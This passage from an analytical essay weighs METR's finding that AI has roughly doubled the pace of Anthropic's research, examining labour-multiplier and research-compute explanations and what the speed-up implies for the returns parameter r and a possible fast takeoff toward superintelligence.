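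Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show competitors how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and says many of METR's conclusions match his own. A company preparing to sell shares might want investors to believe its research is accelerating, but METR says it took no payment and reached its conclusions independently.

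The finding also changed some experts' minds. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to the AI newsletter thezvi. According to 80,000 Hours, the report has made him think superintelligence within one or two years is much more likely.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In a filing of 10 November, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published a document saying that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably hadn't met it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The filing is therefore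 partly a forecast, and doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement.

OpenAI has rated its GPT-6.2 Astra model High for AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's 2025 definition, a model at that level helps about as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A higher level, Critical, covers research fully automated by AI. The High rating therefore describes how useful the model is to researchers and provides little evidence about whether its improvements would compound.

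### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that the company's training runs weren't growing any faster than before, which rules out one alternative explanation, but it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

To double the overall rate of progress, AI has to more than double the rate of algorithmic progress, because hardware also contributes. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips improve about 1.5-fold, spending on them grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 45% of the combined growth. If chips and spending keep growing at the same rates, algorithms have to improve 3.2 times as fast to double the overall rate.

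Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a similar figure of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because she is unsure how much of the speed-up comes from AI. She then assumes that labour and experiments contribute equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. Under these assumptions, speeding up software progress by some factor requires multiplying labour by the square of that factor, so AI must be multiplying researchers' labour by 4 to 9. Since faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she suggests that the labour multiplier may now be about 10.

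This calculation assumes λ is 1. If λ is 0.6, making software improve 2.5 times as fast would take about 21 times as much labour. Such a large multiplier seems unlikely for AI that mostly assists people, so either λ is higher than 0.6 or some of the speed-up has another cause.

Cotra notes that 10 is close to what Anthropic's employees report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that employees using the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as normal on average, double the figure from a few months earlier. But these estimates came from informal polls on the company's messaging system, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treats them as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because making individuals faster doesn't speed up the whole company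 by the same amount.

The amount of code is a more objective measure. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from this that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. As a rough illustration, if coding accounts for a third of research output and its elasticity of substitution with the rest of the work is 1, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3), or 2. His argument assumes that each line is as useful as before, which is doubtful now that code is so easy to produce. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

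Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a different explanation for part of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but a company also uses computing power for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a good reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

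labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration and compute for 45%. Applying labour's 55% share to METR's 80% leaves 44% for AI. Software could then improve 2.5 times as fast with 2.5 times as much labour and compute. Without the extra compute, the same speedup would require 5.3 times as much labour.

This seems a serious objection to using the measured speed-up as evidence for a software-only explosion. It is less damaging to METR's own claim, since the company might not have wanted the extra compute if AI hadn't provided more ideas to test. The 44% also assumes that Anthropic increased its research compute by the amount that is optimal in the model. If chips were too scarce or expensive for that, AI accounts for more of the speed-up. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier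 labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their compute. Several years of those figures would help to settle the question.

### Assistance or search

Little of the measured acceleration clearly comes from algorithm search. METR's sources said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. According to 80,000 Hours, Claude was doing about a quarter of research work from end to end by August, with people still supervising.

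Assistance and search overlap. One Anthropic researcher quoted by 80,000 Hours described finding promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". That is a small algorithm search in which a person supplies the ideas, Claude turns them into experiments, and the results determine what to pursue. Automating the person's part would make it the kind of search that Si and colleagues ran. But a company could get most of the benefit of faster coding without automating the choice of what to try.

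No published figure separates the two. AlphaEvolve's known 1% reduction in Gemini's training time is far too small to double the rate by itself. A large contribution from search would have to come from many unpublished successes, and the redacted evidence may include some.

Once an assistant makes coding almost instant, speeding up coding further adds little, and the time people need to think and decide limits the pace of research. A search that also chose its own experiments could remove that limit, but only where it has a reliable fitness signal, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked.

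### What a twofold rate implies for r

Progress could double in speed whether r is above or below 1. The value of r determines how the pace changes as software improves, while the doubled speed is an average over one year. AI was also taking over more of the work during that year, which can raise the pace for a while even if r is low.

It is slightly more informative that the pace has lasted. Suppose AI had made software improve 2.5 times as fast in October 2025 and its contribution had then stayed fixed, while staff and chips grew as before. With β at 0.5, the faster progress would have used up easy ideas so quickly that the speed-up fell to about 1.5 times within a year and 1.25 times within two. If METR is right that progress was still about twice as fast in October 2026, AI's contribution has probably grown. But it could have grown because employees learned to use AI better or because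 the company added compute for experiments, and better software would not automatically bring more of either.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. If the speed-up kept increasing, according to 80,000 Hours, two years of progress would take six months, then three months, then six weeks. Cotra writes in a subtitle that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

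The growth model shows how high r would have to be for a fast takeoff. If software is now improving 2.5 times as fast as it used to, a fivefold rise in that speed-up would bring it to 12.5 times. For this to happen within a year and without more chips, software would have to become about 250 times as efficient in that year, and λ would have to exceed β by 0.29. With β at 0.5, this makes r about 1.6 for AI labour alone. If labour and experiments count equally, the combined r would have to be about 3.2, which is near the top of Davidson and Houlden's range. With an r of 1.2 for AI labour alone, the same fivefold rise would take about three years and a ten-million-fold improvement in software, which may well be more than algorithms can provide.

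These figures are too pessimistic if AI still has many research tasks left to take over, since each one would add to the speed-up for a time. Companies will also keep buying chips, so a real takeoff wouldn't depend on software alone. A better test of r would be to follow several more generations of models at a company that publishes its research compute. If the pace of progress kept rising faster than compute growth could explain, even after AI had taken over nearly all the research, r would probably be above 1.
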